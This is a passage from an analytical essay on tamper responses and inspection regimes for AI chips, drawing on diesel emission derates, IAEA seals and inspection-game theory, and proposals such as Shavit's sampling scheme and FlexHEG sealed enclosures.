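| Each enclosure has one detector, with a 0.1% yearly false-alarm rate | 1.4 | 100 |
| Each chip has its own sensor, and any alarm shuts down the whole enclosure | 97 | Almost 7,000 |

The second arrangement loses as many chips on average as the first, but an alarm is much more likely to be real. Five real attempts, each on a different enclosure, would outnumber the false alarms by more than three to one. However, an enclosure that large has more surface to monitor and more heat and vibration inside, so matching the false-alarm rate of a single chip would be difficult. In the third arrangement, each enclosure has seventy-two possible sources of false alarms and about a 7 per cent chance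 of one each year, so any response more severe than an alert is hard to justify.

These averages are based on the assumption that false alarms are independent, but a defective batch of sensors could produce thousands at once. If 5 per cent of the chips developed the same fault in a single year, 5,000 would shut down, as many as the ordinary rate would produce in fifty years. This would cause serious disruption even if the chips only halted, and would be disastrous if they destroyed themselves.

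Compensation could help honest owners. Replacing 100 chips a year would cost $3 million, or $30 for each chip in the country. But whoever paid would have to tell the 100 innocent owners from the five guilty ones. Paying everyone would add only $150,000, but it would remove the penalty for tampering, which was the reason for destroying the chips.

### Engines that slow down

Diesel engines provide evidence of what happens when an automatic response is severe and false alarms are common. Since 2010, nearly all diesel trucks on American roads have used diesel exhaust fluid, a urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Many tractors and construction machines use it too. An owner might let the tank run dry to save money, so US rules led manufacturers to make engines lose power when the fluid ran out or when the system detected a fault or tampering. The power cuts can limit a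 vehicle to five miles an hour, according to *Diesel Exhaust Fluid*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

The engine recovers once someone fixes the cause, so this response belongs in the middle of the scale. But even a response that is easy to reverse may do serious harm while it lasts. A farmer can't get back a lost day of harvest, and a truck crawling along a motorway is dangerous.

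The sensors also fail. EPA (2025) describes a 2021 sensor error that caused failures across all vehicle and engine brands and led to an industry-wide recall. A calculation that assumes alarms are independent leaves out this kind of shared fault.

EPA has relaxed the power cuts in stages. A rule it finalised in 2022 requires engines to give more warning, starting with model year 2027. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the agency expected this to limit drivers' frustration and reduce the risk that they would disable their emission controls completely. In August 2025 EPA issued guidance for vehicles already in use, citing failing sensors, safety and economic hardship. The guidance gave operators of farm equipment up to 100 hours to resolve a problem instead of four. Manufacturers don't have to follow it, because EPA can't legally require changes to vehicles in use, but they have made new software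 available for over a million engines, according to an EPA timeline (2026).

In March 2026 the agency addressed the false alarms themselves by telling manufacturers that they could remove fluid-quality sensors and rely on nitrogen oxide sensors instead. Cannon (2026), in *EPA strikes DEF sensor requirement, seeks to end derates over fluid quality*, describes this as a move towards monitoring actual emissions. The fluid matters only because it reduces emissions, so measuring emissions directly should avoid stopping a truck whose exhaust is clean.

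In July 2026, EPA proposed ending the power cuts on new engines. Drivers would instead get visible or audible alerts and could keep driving until they could safely deal with the problem. EPA (2026) argued that sudden losses of speed endanger drivers and reduce productivity. The law firm Van Ness Feldman notes that the existing power cuts could continue through model year 2028 under the proposal. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November, according to Clark (2026) in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

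Environmental groups oppose the change. NRDC (2026), writing for a coalition, argues that the amendments would deeply undermine the nitrogen oxide reductions the original standards were meant to achieve, and that ending the power cuts would encourage tampering and other violations. EPA expected in 2022 that gentler power cuts would reduce tampering, while NRDC expects that removing them would increase it. Both could be right, because drivers have less reason to disable the system if they get several days to find a replacement sensor, but also less reason to fix it if they face only a warning light.

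### Did the power cuts cause tampering?

*Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), EPA's review of evidence from its investigations, estimated that owners had disabled or removed the emission controls on more than 550,000 American diesel pickups over about ten years. That was around 15 per cent of the diesel trucks sold with such controls in the period, according to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. EPA attributes more than 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides to the devices used.

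The estimate came from sales records, inspections and interviews in EPA investigations. DieselNet (2020) described it as probably the first attempt anywhere to measure emission-system tampering on this scale. Because the estimate covers only sellers that EPA had investigated, the true number is probably higher.

The figures can't show that harsh power cuts drove half a million owners to tamper. Owners also wanted more power, better mileage or a different look, as The Day reported, and removing the controls saves the cost of repairing them. Owners would have had these motives even without the power cuts. The estimate also covers pickups, whereas EPA's recent announcements mostly describe complaints from truckers and farmers, who use other machines and lose more money when one stops. The estimate includes no comparison group of similar trucks without power cuts.

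The recent changes could provide one. If operators who got the 100-hour software remove their controls less often than similar operators who still have four hours, severity was probably part of the reason operators removed them. Researchers would have to account for operators who have already removed the controls, since they have no use for the update. Comparing engines built before and after the power cuts end would also help, though other parts of the rule may change at the same time.

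Until someone does that work, the most that theory can offer is a test of when a severe response would backfire. In the earlier calculation, an owner who left the hardware alone lost nothing. But an honest owner also faces false alarms, and successful tampering may get rid of them. Let *f* be the chance that untouched hardware shuts down falsely during the time someone owns it, and let *V*, *c*, *d* and *L* keep their earlier meanings: the value of success, the cost of the attempt, the chance of detection and the loss when the response fires. The owner who does nothing can expect to lose *fL*. Tampering therefore pays better than leaving the hardware alone if:

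(1 − *d*)*V* − *c* > (*d* − *f*)*L*

A bigger loss discourages tampering if detection is more likely than a false alarm, because the right-hand side is then positive. But if false alarms are more likely, a bigger loss makes tampering more attractive, because tampering is then the best way to avoid the penalty.

Some diesel owners may well have been in that position, with unreliable sensors and little chance of getting caught. Owners of AI chips probably wouldn't be, at the false-alarm rate assumed here. A chip with a 0.1 per cent yearly rate has a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm over five years, while even the quiet attacker in the earlier example has a 20 per cent chance of being detected. The yearly false-alarm rate would have to reach about 4.4 per cent before a heavier penalty encouraged this attacker to tamper.

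The enclosure that shuts down whenever any of its 72 sensors raises an alarm is well past that point, with a 30 per cent chance of a false alarm over five years. If a false alarm destroys $2.2 million of hardware, even an owner with no interest in breaking any rule could decide to disable the sensors, because doing so with the quiet method would gain them about $220,000 on average, before paying for the method.

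The diesel case also suggests that false alarms may lead regulators to weaken or drop a rule. Within a year, EPA went from lengthening the delay before a power cut to proposing that new engines only warn the driver. The agency was loosening other parts of the same rule, including its warranty requirements, so anger about failing sensors may not explain the whole change. But complaints from truckers and farmers gave the agency a popular reason to make it. Companies that had lost expensive chips to faulty sensors would presumably lobby at least as hard, and a government could withdraw from a treaty over such losses.

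### How severe the response should be

A more severe response is worthwhile only if its extra benefit against attackers exceeds its extra harm to everyone else. With 100 false alarms for every five real attempts, the response affects twenty innocent owners per real attempt. If permanently disabling a chip costs an innocent owner $30,000 more than a reversible response would, it has to bring at least $600,000 of extra benefit per real attempt. A benefit that large is implausible when the attacker is a thief with one stolen chip, but more plausible when the attacker is a government trying to escape a limit on training dangerous AI systems.

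The sum should also include the attempts that a severe response deters. Perhaps only five owners tampered because the rest were afraid of losing their chips, and a milder response would have led to fifty attempts. Deterrence is the best argument for severity, but nobody has the data to settle whether the argument holds for AI chips. The threat also deters only people who expect the device to detect them, and the high thresholds used with irreversible responses make detection less likely.

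A device can avoid much of the conflict by separating what it must do immediately from what can wait. It must erase its keys at once, but destroying the chip is less urgent. A chip that erases its keys and halts gives an attacker neither secrets nor computing power, and people can decide later whether to restore it. Weaker signs of interference, such as a reading slightly outside the normal range, could trigger only an alert. The designer could set the threshold for alerts low, because a false alarm would destroy nothing.

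Requiring two detectors to agree before a severe response would reduce false alarms further, but attackers would then need to defeat only one of them. If each independently detects 90 per cent of attempts, both will detect only 81 per cent. Cold or a power fault might also affect both detectors at once, and the second would then add little protection against false alarms.

Smugglers could hardly submit a chip for examination, so a halt that only an examiner can lift would be permanent for them but temporary for honest owners. A licensed owner who had tampered might still risk an examination. Suppose all 105 owners apply, five of whom have tampered, and the examiners clear every innocent owner but miss one of the five tampered chips. They would return 101 chips to service, one of them tampered with. Because that proportion is much higher than among chips that have never shut down, there is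 good reason to copy IBM's idea of a certificate that records the revival. A regulator could then bar revived chips from the most sensitive work.

The weak point of a reversible halt is the revival procedure, because an attacker who could imitate the examiner's authority could undo every shutdown. A chip that has destroyed itself can't be revived this way. Against a state-level opponent in a treaty, that may be reason enough to disable chips permanently, provided the false-alarm rate is far below 0.1 per cent and independent examiners can't reach the site. In a declared data centre that inspectors can visit, erasing the keys and halting the chip seems the better choice.

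### Why owners may hide accidents

A severe response also gives people a reason to hide accidents that don't set off an alarm. Suppose a technician drops a tool and dents an enclosure, but the chips keep working. Reporting the dent might lead a regulator to withdraw the enclosure's certificate or order its replacement. Even an owner who has done nothing wrong therefore has a reason to straighten the metal and say nothing. The technician may hide the dent from the owner for the same reason.

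If reporting an accidental dent means losing $2.2 million of hardware, and an inspector would find a concealed dent one time in ten, the fine for concealing it has to exceed $22 million before reporting is less expensive. If reporting leads only to an examination and new keys at a cost of $50,000, a fine of a little over $500,000 is enough. A milder response to reported accidents encourages honesty more than any fine a court is likely to impose.

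Owners may also avoid maintenance that could accidentally set off the sensors. An owner may leave a failing fan in place, for example, and the module may then overheat, which Thales' modules also treat as tampering. Avoiding maintenance would be more expensive with sealed AI racks, because technicians would need to service many parts inside one protected boundary.

Concealed accidents make real tampering harder to detect. Smith and Weingart warned that a user who is also the attacker can't be trusted to report signs of an attack, and an honest user who conceals damage behaves the same way. Imagine that technicians accidentally damage 50 enclosures in a year and conceal 40 of the accidents, while attackers leave similar marks on five others. Eight in nine cases of unreported damage would then be innocent, so an inspector who finds one will probably accept the owner's excuse. If only one accident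 went unreported, just one case in six would be innocent.

Attackers could respond by reporting their own tampering as an accident, so someone would still have to examine every enclosure before issuing new keys. But each false report would lead to an inspection, and a data centre that reported accidental damage ten times as often as its neighbours would have to explain why.

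## Tamper evidence and inspection instead of shutdown

A chip could also keep working when someone tampers with it. The tampering would leave traces, which an inspector would find weeks or months later. People would then decide how to respond, for example by fining the owner, refusing the next licence or leaving a treaty. A false alarm would lead to an investigation but wouldn't destroy anything. However, the attacker could use the chip until the tampering was found.

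### Seals and cameras at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has relied on tamper evidence and inspection for decades. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them, and they put seals on vault doors, storage cabinets and reactor lids. The seals are easy to cut, but they are meant to ensure that nobody can open what is sealed without the agency finding out.

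The most common type of seal is a metal button in two parts. Weichselbraun, a former intern in the agency's safeguards department, describes how these seals are made, used and checked in *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*. A factory in the United States stamps a serial number on the cap. At a laboratory near Vienna, technicians drop hot solder inside the cap and scratch it as it hardens, which gives each seal a pattern that should be unique. Technicians at headquarters then photograph both parts for a database. In the field, an inspector passes a cord or wire through the seal, ties a prescribed knot and snaps the cap over it. When the seal comes back to Vienna, technicians check the knot too. A seal costs up to $40, about $3 of it for materials and the rest for administration.

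The scratches make it harder to replace a cut seal with a copy. A forger would have to reproduce their pattern, which is hidden inside the cap, and the agency has a photograph of the original to compare it with.

The IAEA uses about 22,000 of these seals a year and has used the design for more than forty years. Its technicians consider the seals robust because nobody has yet defeated one, meaning opened it without leaving evidence. Weichselbraun quotes a seal expert's reply that "defeated seals are never detected". One would expect a clean record if the seals were excellent, but also if a few forgeries had been good enough to escape notice.

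The agency has since adopted a seal made of aluminium and polycarbonate with a unique etched pattern. According to NEI Magazine, the agency wanted better tamper indication and a seal that inspectors could verify in the field. If a seal has to be sent to Vienna for verification, a cheat has more time before the tampering is detected.

Cameras record what happened around the seals. The IAEA has more than 1,400 of them, along with about 400 radiation and other sensors. Some send their data to the agency in real time. Inspectors review data from the others when they visit and compare it with what the operator declared. The newer cameras have long-lasting batteries and tamper-indicating housings, because a camera altered without detection could mislead inspectors.

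Inspection takes many visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 locations, an average of a little over two per location.

### What counts as a finding

Radiation, weather and accidents sometimes damage seals, and the agency has an error code for knots that its inspectors tied badly. A damaged seal is therefore a reason to investigate, and someone has to judge whether it indicates tampering.

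Even an undisputed break doesn't settle that. In August 2005, workers at a uranium-conversion plant in Isfahan, Iran, cut the agency's seals and began feeding uranium concentrate into the production line. Iran had notified the agency, so it was clear who had cut them. The agency's Board of Governors held an emergency meeting within days and expressed serious concern. In September it found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreements. Iran removed more seals at Natanz in January 2006, and in February the board referred the case to the UN Security Council. The political circumstances had changed more than the physical evidence since July 2004, when Iran removed seals from centrifuge equipment and, Weichselbraun notes, there was no comparable outcry.

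The seals at Isfahan gave a clear warning but couldn't stop the plant, and the referral came six months after the first seal was cut. If the equipment had disabled itself, Iran would have had to repair or replace it before running the plant. But the board had room to negotiate and weigh Iran's explanation, which an automatic response would not have allowed.

A commentary published by the Acronym Institute criticises the agency for adapting seals, including the metal button, from American domestic use. US laboratory staff maintained that they had modified the seals first. The criticism matters because a domestic operator usually wants to catch the thief, but under a treaty the operator's own government may cut the seal. AI chips raise the same problem because their makers designed the current security features for commercial clouds.

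### IBM's case against relying on evidence

Smith and Weingart did not rely on tamper evidence alone for the 4758 because they feared that a tampered card could be perfectly reassembled. The same fear made them wary of reviving erased cards.

They also asked who would inspect the card. The customer who unpacks it probably has no forensic training, and may be the attacker. The manufacturer has the skill, but may not want to be liable for wrongly declaring a card untouched. Two parties using the cards to deal with each other may be on different continents, with no trusted witness at the other end. IBM therefore wanted a card that could prove its condition remotely.

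An inspectorate solves much of this problem. IAEA inspectors are trained to check seals and have a reason to do it, and they don't have to rely on what the plant operator says about a seal's condition. But better inspectors don't help if the reassembled device shows no sign of tampering.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, is more optimistic about this. He agrees that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can undermine its electronic protections, but argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. They disagree partly because Smith and Weingart were considering a card with many components, where an attacker might swap one and reseal the package, rather than damage to the chip itself. An AI accelerator is a chip mounted on a board with other components,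 so both analyses are partly relevant. A blind trial in which inspectors tried to pick tampered boards out of a mixed batch would be better evidence than either judgement.

The IAEA's scratched solder suggests a partial answer to IBM, because a random pattern is easier to see than to reproduce. If the manufacturer photographs such a pattern before the device leaves the factory, an attacker has to preserve it or forge it. The pattern protects only the surface it is on, so the packaging has to enclose everything worth altering. Reuel and colleagues consider such packaging an open problem for AI accelerators, which need a lot of cooling and fast connections to other chips.

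### How much the attacker minds being found out

Evidence deters only people who care about discovery. CNAS therefore distinguishes three settings, whose definitions *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adopts:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being discovered.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught.
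- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very significant resources and don't care who finds out.

The first setting includes a cloud company that might understate how much computing it does to reduce paperwork. The second includes a government that signs a treaty and plans to cheat secretly. The third includes a smuggler's customer in a country beyond the regulator's reach and a government that has decided to break the treaty openly. Seals would do little to stop either of them, as was the case at Isfahan.

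CNAS calls tamper-evident chips a promising and relatively feasible next step, and thinks they could be secure enough where people can occasionally inspect the hardware. Further hardening would make inspections less necessary. The designers of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees also propose starting with tamper evidence.

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by capability. The first is commercial firms that avoid licence fees or reporting rules, mostly by interfering with software. The second is well-funded non-state groups that could physically attack some chips, and the third is states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. He argues that protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers, and should leave evidence when a state attacks its own chips. A state might defeat the protection on any one chip, but doing so thousands of times would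 be economically implausible, so he thinks detecting tampering matters more for governance than making chips tamper-proof.

The argument is persuasive for a state that wants to appear compliant. But Ansari's tiers measure ability, and a state in his top tier may be in either the covert or the open setting. It may also move from covert to open when relations get worse. Evidence of tampering would then stop deterring it at about the time the other side most needs protection.

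Ansari acknowledges another gap, writing that the more serious threat from states is a backdoor added during design or manufacture. Every chip would be altered before it was sealed, so the seals would all be intact and comparing one chip with another would reveal no difference. Inspectors would have to take some chips apart and compare them with the approved design. Ansari rates physical inspection in general as deployable now, but he also cites an auditing framework whose highest level, which includes destructive testing of hardware samples, isn't yet feasible.

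### How many chips to check

No inspectorate could examine every AI chip in a large country, and it doesn't need to. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, and that data-centre operators then produce them. If a fraction *q* of a large fleet has been tampered with and each check notices tampering with probability *d*, the chance that *n* checks find at least one tampered chip is:

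1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ

Suppose an owner has tampered with 1 per cent of the chips. If inspectors always recognise a tampered chip, checking 300 gives them about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they notice only half of the tampered chips they examine, the chance falls to about 78 per cent, and they would need to check about 600 chips to bring it back to 95 per cent.

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on the fraction that have been tampered with, and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If that fraction is 1 per cent, a sample of 300 works as well for ten million chips as for 100,000. But 1 per cent of ten million is 100,000 chips, and a cheat may need far fewer. If only 1,000 of the ten million had been tampered with, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, even if they recognised every tampered chip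 they checked.

The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent. Inspectors may instead miss half of all tampering because there is an even chance that they can't recognise the method the owner used. In that case 300 checks have only about a 48 per cent chance of success, and more checks can't raise it above 50 per cent unless the examination itself improves.

Inspectors also have to draw chips individually, and the owner must not be able to guess which. Opening four server racks of 72 chips each is much easier than finding 300 chips scattered across a data centre, but if the owner has tampered with every chip in 1 per cent of the racks and none in the others, inspecting four racks gives only a 4 per cent chance of finding a tampered chip.

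Some findings of tampering will be false. If inspectors wrongly suspect one untouched chip in a thousand, a sample of 300 has about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. A second examination can clear the chip, but that would be too late if the chip had already destroyed itself.

### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit applies this kind of sampling to large training runs. In his scheme, each chip's firmware occasionally saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. It does this at random times so that the owner can't swap in a harmless model beforehand. The owner also keeps a record of how each model was trained. Inspectors choose chips at random and check their serial numbers to confirm that the owner hasn't secretly sold them. They also compare the fingerprints with the training records and check that nobody has tampered with the logging. An owner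 who doesn't want inspectors in the data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.

How many chips inspectors must check depends on the size of the training run they want to catch. Suppose a rule forbids runs of more than 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and an owner with 100,000 H100s performs twice that many. The forbidden half would take one H100 about 115,000 days, so finishing it in 30 days takes about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the fleet. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 5 per cent of those chips will have saved none in that time. Shavit calculates that roughly 770 checks a year, or 63 a month, would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips that had saved a fingerprint.

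The owner could disable the logging on all 3,800 chips, but the same inspectors would then have 3,800 tampered chips to find. If the inspectors recognised tampering only half the time, they would need about 120 checks a month for the same 90 per cent. Running the work on fewer chips for longer barely helps the owner, because the inspectors come back every month.

Shavit's worldwide estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about the same size anywhere would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. If there were ten times as many chips, catching a run of that size would take about ten times as many inspectors, though the very largest runs use so many chips that a much smaller sample would catch them.

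Shavit assumes that the owner is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, who breaks the rule only if they can still appear to obey it. This is CNAS's covert setting. Shavit treats a refusal to produce a chip as a sign of guilt in itself. The scheme covers only chips that the inspectors know about, and a great many chips already sold lack the security features it needs.

### When inspection deters

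Sampling gives the chance that one visit finds tampering. Whether that deters an owner also depends on how often inspectors visit and what happens afterwards. Suppose tampering gains the owner *G*, inspectors visit with probability *r*, and a visit notices the tampering with probability *d*. An owner who is caught loses the gain and pays a further *L*. On average, tampering earns:

(1 − *rd*)*G* − *rdL*

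This is zero or less once the inspection rate *r* reaches *G*/(*d*(*G* + *L*)). If *G* is 100, *L* is 400 and inspectors notice tampering 80 per cent of the time, inspecting a quarter of the sites is enough. If the penalty *L* were only 20, the required rate would be 104 per cent, so even inspecting every site wouldn't deter tampering.

In that formula, being caught cancels the gain, as an automatic shutdown would if it worked in time. Inspectors usually arrive later, and an owner who has finished training a forbidden model may keep it because, as Shavit notes, model weights can be copied undetectably. If the owner keeps the gain, the required rate rises to *G*/(*dL*), or 31 per cent in the example. Owners must also believe that the penalty will be imposed. If the authorities act on only half of their findings, a penalty of 400 deters no more than a penalty of 200 that is always imposed.

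With the original numbers, the inspectors can choose between thorough visits to a few sites and quick visits to many. If 1 per cent of the chips are tampered with and a check detects tampering half the time, inspectors can deter tampering by checking either 300 chips at about a quarter of the sites or 45 chips at every site. The second option takes about 40 per cent fewer checks but four times as many visits.

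### The inspection game

Inspectors don't want to pay for visits that find nothing, and the political scientist George Tsebelis showed that this can make heavier penalties useless. Suppose a visit costs the inspectors 4, catching a tamperer is worth 50 to them, and a visit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting any tampering. A visit is then worthwhile only if more than 10 per cent of owners are tampering. Below that rate, inspectors stop visiting and tampering becomes attractive again, while above it they visit more often and owners stop. The two sides are in balance when 10 per cent of owners tamper and inspectors visit just often enough to leave owners indifferent between tampering and complying.

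Raising the penalty from 400 to 900 halves the number of visits needed to keep owners indifferent. It doesn't change what a visit is worth to the inspectors, so the share of owners who tamper stays the same:

| | Penalty of 400 | Penalty of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites inspected | 25% | 12.5% |
| Sites where the owner tampers | 10% | 10% |
| Sites where inspectors catch tampering | 2% | 1% |
| Sites where tampering goes unnoticed | 8% | 9% |

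The heavier penalty saves money on inspections but slightly increases undetected tampering. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the share of owners who tamper, and a higher detection rate would also reduce it.

However, inspectors can commit themselves in advance. Michael Maschler analysed this kind of leadership in the 1960s, and Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir treat it in their survey of inspection games. If the inspectors announce that they will visit slightly more than 25 per cent of sites, and owners believe them, every owner does better by complying. With the heavier penalty of 900, the inspectors can announce slightly more than 12.5 per cent, which saves money without reducing compliance.

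The promise to inspect is hard to keep because inspectors who deter everyone find nothing year after year, and a finance ministry may question the expense. A treaty that fixed the number of visits and their funding would make the promise more credible than an agency's own annual plan would. The agency should publish the rate of inspections but not the dates, since short notice and random timing give owners less opportunity to prepare a cover-up. Operators of secretive data centres will resist surprise visits, though. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, regard the conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

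### Concealment that has to last

In the earlier payoff example, an attacker who got past the sensors had succeeded. With tamper evidence, the attacker has to keep the tampering hidden for longer, because the trace stays on the device and every inspection is another chance to find it. If each inspection independently has a 20 per cent chance of finding the trace, the chance that at least one of five finds it is 67 per cent. Inspections that all use the same method probably aren't independent, but the methods may change over several years. A better microscope or a newly discovered sign of forgery would let inspectors find tampering that earlier inspections missed, and the attacker can't practise against a method that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors can also re-examine seals and photographs they already have.

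This should worry a government more than a smuggler, because a state that cheats on a ten-year treaty has to hope that inspectors will still find no sign of tampering in the tenth year and that none of the technicians involved will talk. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests giving inspectors broad authority to interview staff and collect tips.

But with tamper evidence, the attacker has until the next inspection to hide the damage. If inspectors come every six months and catch tampering half of the time, it goes undetected for nine months on average, which is long enough for several 30-day training runs. Cameras reduce the time an owner has alone with the hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* goes further and makes guards and access controls a precondition, so inspectors mainly have to check that the equipment is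 wired and installed correctly and don't need to examine the silicon in depth.

The easiest way to hide a tampered chip may be to use it for a few months and then scrap it along with the data centre's ordinary failed chips. Inspectors would then find only untouched chips. To prevent this, the rules would have to require owners to keep failed chips until inspectors had sampled them too. The rules would also have to treat a missing chip as seriously as a broken seal.

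## Sealed enclosures proposed for AI chips

Tamper-evident packaging would make AI chips easier to inspect, but today's accelerators don't have it. Their security features mainly protect a customer's data from other software. On recent Nvidia GPUs, confidential computing sets up a protected region of memory so that the server's operator can't read what a customer is doing there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of this feature, describes one small processor on the GPU that goes through a verified start-up and another that appears to create the protected region. The researchers tested a single GPU because the feature did not yet work across several on their machine, whereas large training runs use thousands. Commercial features like this one are largely not designed to protect against physical attack.

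The most detailed plan for adding physical protection is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned a three-part study of the design, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* is the overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, covers the engineering.

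### The parts of a FlexHEG device

A FlexHEG device contains an AI accelerator and a much smaller chip called the guarantee processor, which checks whether the accelerator's work follows an agreed set of rules. A sealed enclosure with tamper sensors surrounds both chips and the accelerator's memory.

The guarantee processor needs reliable information about the accelerator's work. An accelerator in a forbidden training run does much the same arithmetic as one doing something harmless, so Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to monitor traffic between accelerators as well. They prefer that everything entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read, so that nobody has to trust or even understand the inside of the accelerator. The device also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, so that someone tapping the cables can't read or alter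 it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest building the guarantee processor into the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Outside companies can make these cards, and Amazon already fits its own to Nvidia's racks. The processor can be fairly small because it can check a sample of the work. They would like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, about 0.5 per cent of the total. If it repeated one in every 192 operations, chosen at random, and the owner had falsified 1,000 operations, it would have a 99.5 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the false ones.

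The guarantee processor can also reduce a detailed record to a short signed claim, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Harack, Trager and colleagues describe in their Oxford report, but only if both sides trust the guarantee processor. The designers would publish its design so that anyone could compare it with randomly chosen chips. They also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions, so that if one gave a different result, the other two would override it.

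The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on the work. It might act as a dead-man switch, requiring the owner to install an update, perhaps every three months, and blocking the accelerator after a missed update until the owner did so.

The tamper response's sensors and circuits have no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. If a hostile government gained control of the updates, it could block every chip that accepted them, but it couldn't make the chips erase their keys or destroy themselves. The drawback is that nobody could cancel a false alarm remotely.

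*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote after a workshop in August 2024, instead suggests that several protective mechanisms could check and trigger one another. The device would be harder to attack because attackers couldn't study the mechanisms one at a time, but a fault in one could set off all the others. If one of the linked mechanisms accepted remote updates, the link would also undo the separation that FlexHEG requires.

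### Two responses for two goals

A FlexHEG device that detects tampering wipes the secrets on both chips and, optionally, disables the accelerator permanently. Petrie and Aarne list electrical, fuse-based and heat-based ways of disabling it.

Petrie and Aarne argue that how an enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what the device is for. If it protects data, such as a company's AI model, erasing the data and keys is enough, as long as the owner finds out. But if it is meant to stop its owner from breaking a rule later, it has to disable the accelerator before the attacker can remove the rules, because an owner who only wants computing power can do without the keys. If the aim is only to verify what a chip has already done, they think an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering is enough.

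The payoff formula from the discussion of concealment supports this division. Suppose an owner would gain $30,000 by freeing a chip from its rules, and each attempt costs $5,000. If a detected attempt fails but costs the owner nothing more, tampering pays unless the device detects more than 83 per cent of attempts. If detection also destroys a $30,000 chip, detecting 42 per cent of attempts is enough to make tampering unprofitable.

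A thief who wants a model is much harder to deter. If the model is worth $300 million and the device detects 99 per cent of attempts, each attempt is still worth $3 million on average. Losing a $30,000 chip barely changes that, so permanently disabling the chip would deter the thief little more than erasing the data would.

Damaging a PUF enclosure destroys its key. This can disable the accelerator without any destructive mechanism, but only if the key protects something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would hold against a sophisticated attacker. If a usable copy of the firmware leaked from the manufacturer, it could restore every disabled chip of that type.

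### Heat, repairs and batteries

Heat limited how fast IBM's sealed 4758 card could run, and AI chips produce far more of it, with Nvidia's B200 giving off up to 1,200 watts. A sealed enclosure has to go either between the chip and its cooling plate or around both.

A barrier between the chip and the plate has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference needed to push heat through a layer is:

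Δ*T* = *Pt* / (*kA*)

Here *P* is the heat in watts, *t* the thickness of the layer, *k* how well the material conducts heat, and *A* the layer's area. Plastics typically conduct about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If a plastic film 0.3 millimetres thick, like the German PUF envelope, covered a chip of 16 square centimetres, moving 1,200 watts through it would take a temperature difference of more than 1,100 °C. A film one tenth as thick would still need about 110 °C. Copper tracks in the film would help somewhat, but an ordinary plastic mesh can't be used over the chip.

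If the enclosure also surrounds the cooling plate, heat needs another way across the boundary. An air-cooled machine needs openings for the air. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal foam, which leaves no straight path inside, and using radio waves to check that nobody has disturbed the foam. In a liquid-cooled machine, the pipes could pass through the boundary, or liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside and transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary. These ideas are untested.

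The enclosure could hold anything from one chip to a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack and don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But the more chips an enclosure holds, the sooner one will need repair, and for security it would be better never to open the enclosure once it is sealed.

Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough idea of how often hardware problems occur. Petrie and Aarne report that the run used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, so at most about 363 were hardware problems. The table applies that rate to enclosures of three sizes, using the chip price from earlier examples.

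| Enclosure | Chips | Heat from the chips | Value of the chips | Hardware interruptions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1.2 kW | $30,000 | 0.15 |
| One server tray | 4 | 4.8 kW | $120,000 | 0.6 |
| One rack | 72 | 86 kW | $2.2 million | 11 |

A restart would fix many of these problems, so the last column overstates how often a technician would have to open the enclosure. But a rack that technicians had to open even twice a year would be poorly suited to permanent sealing.

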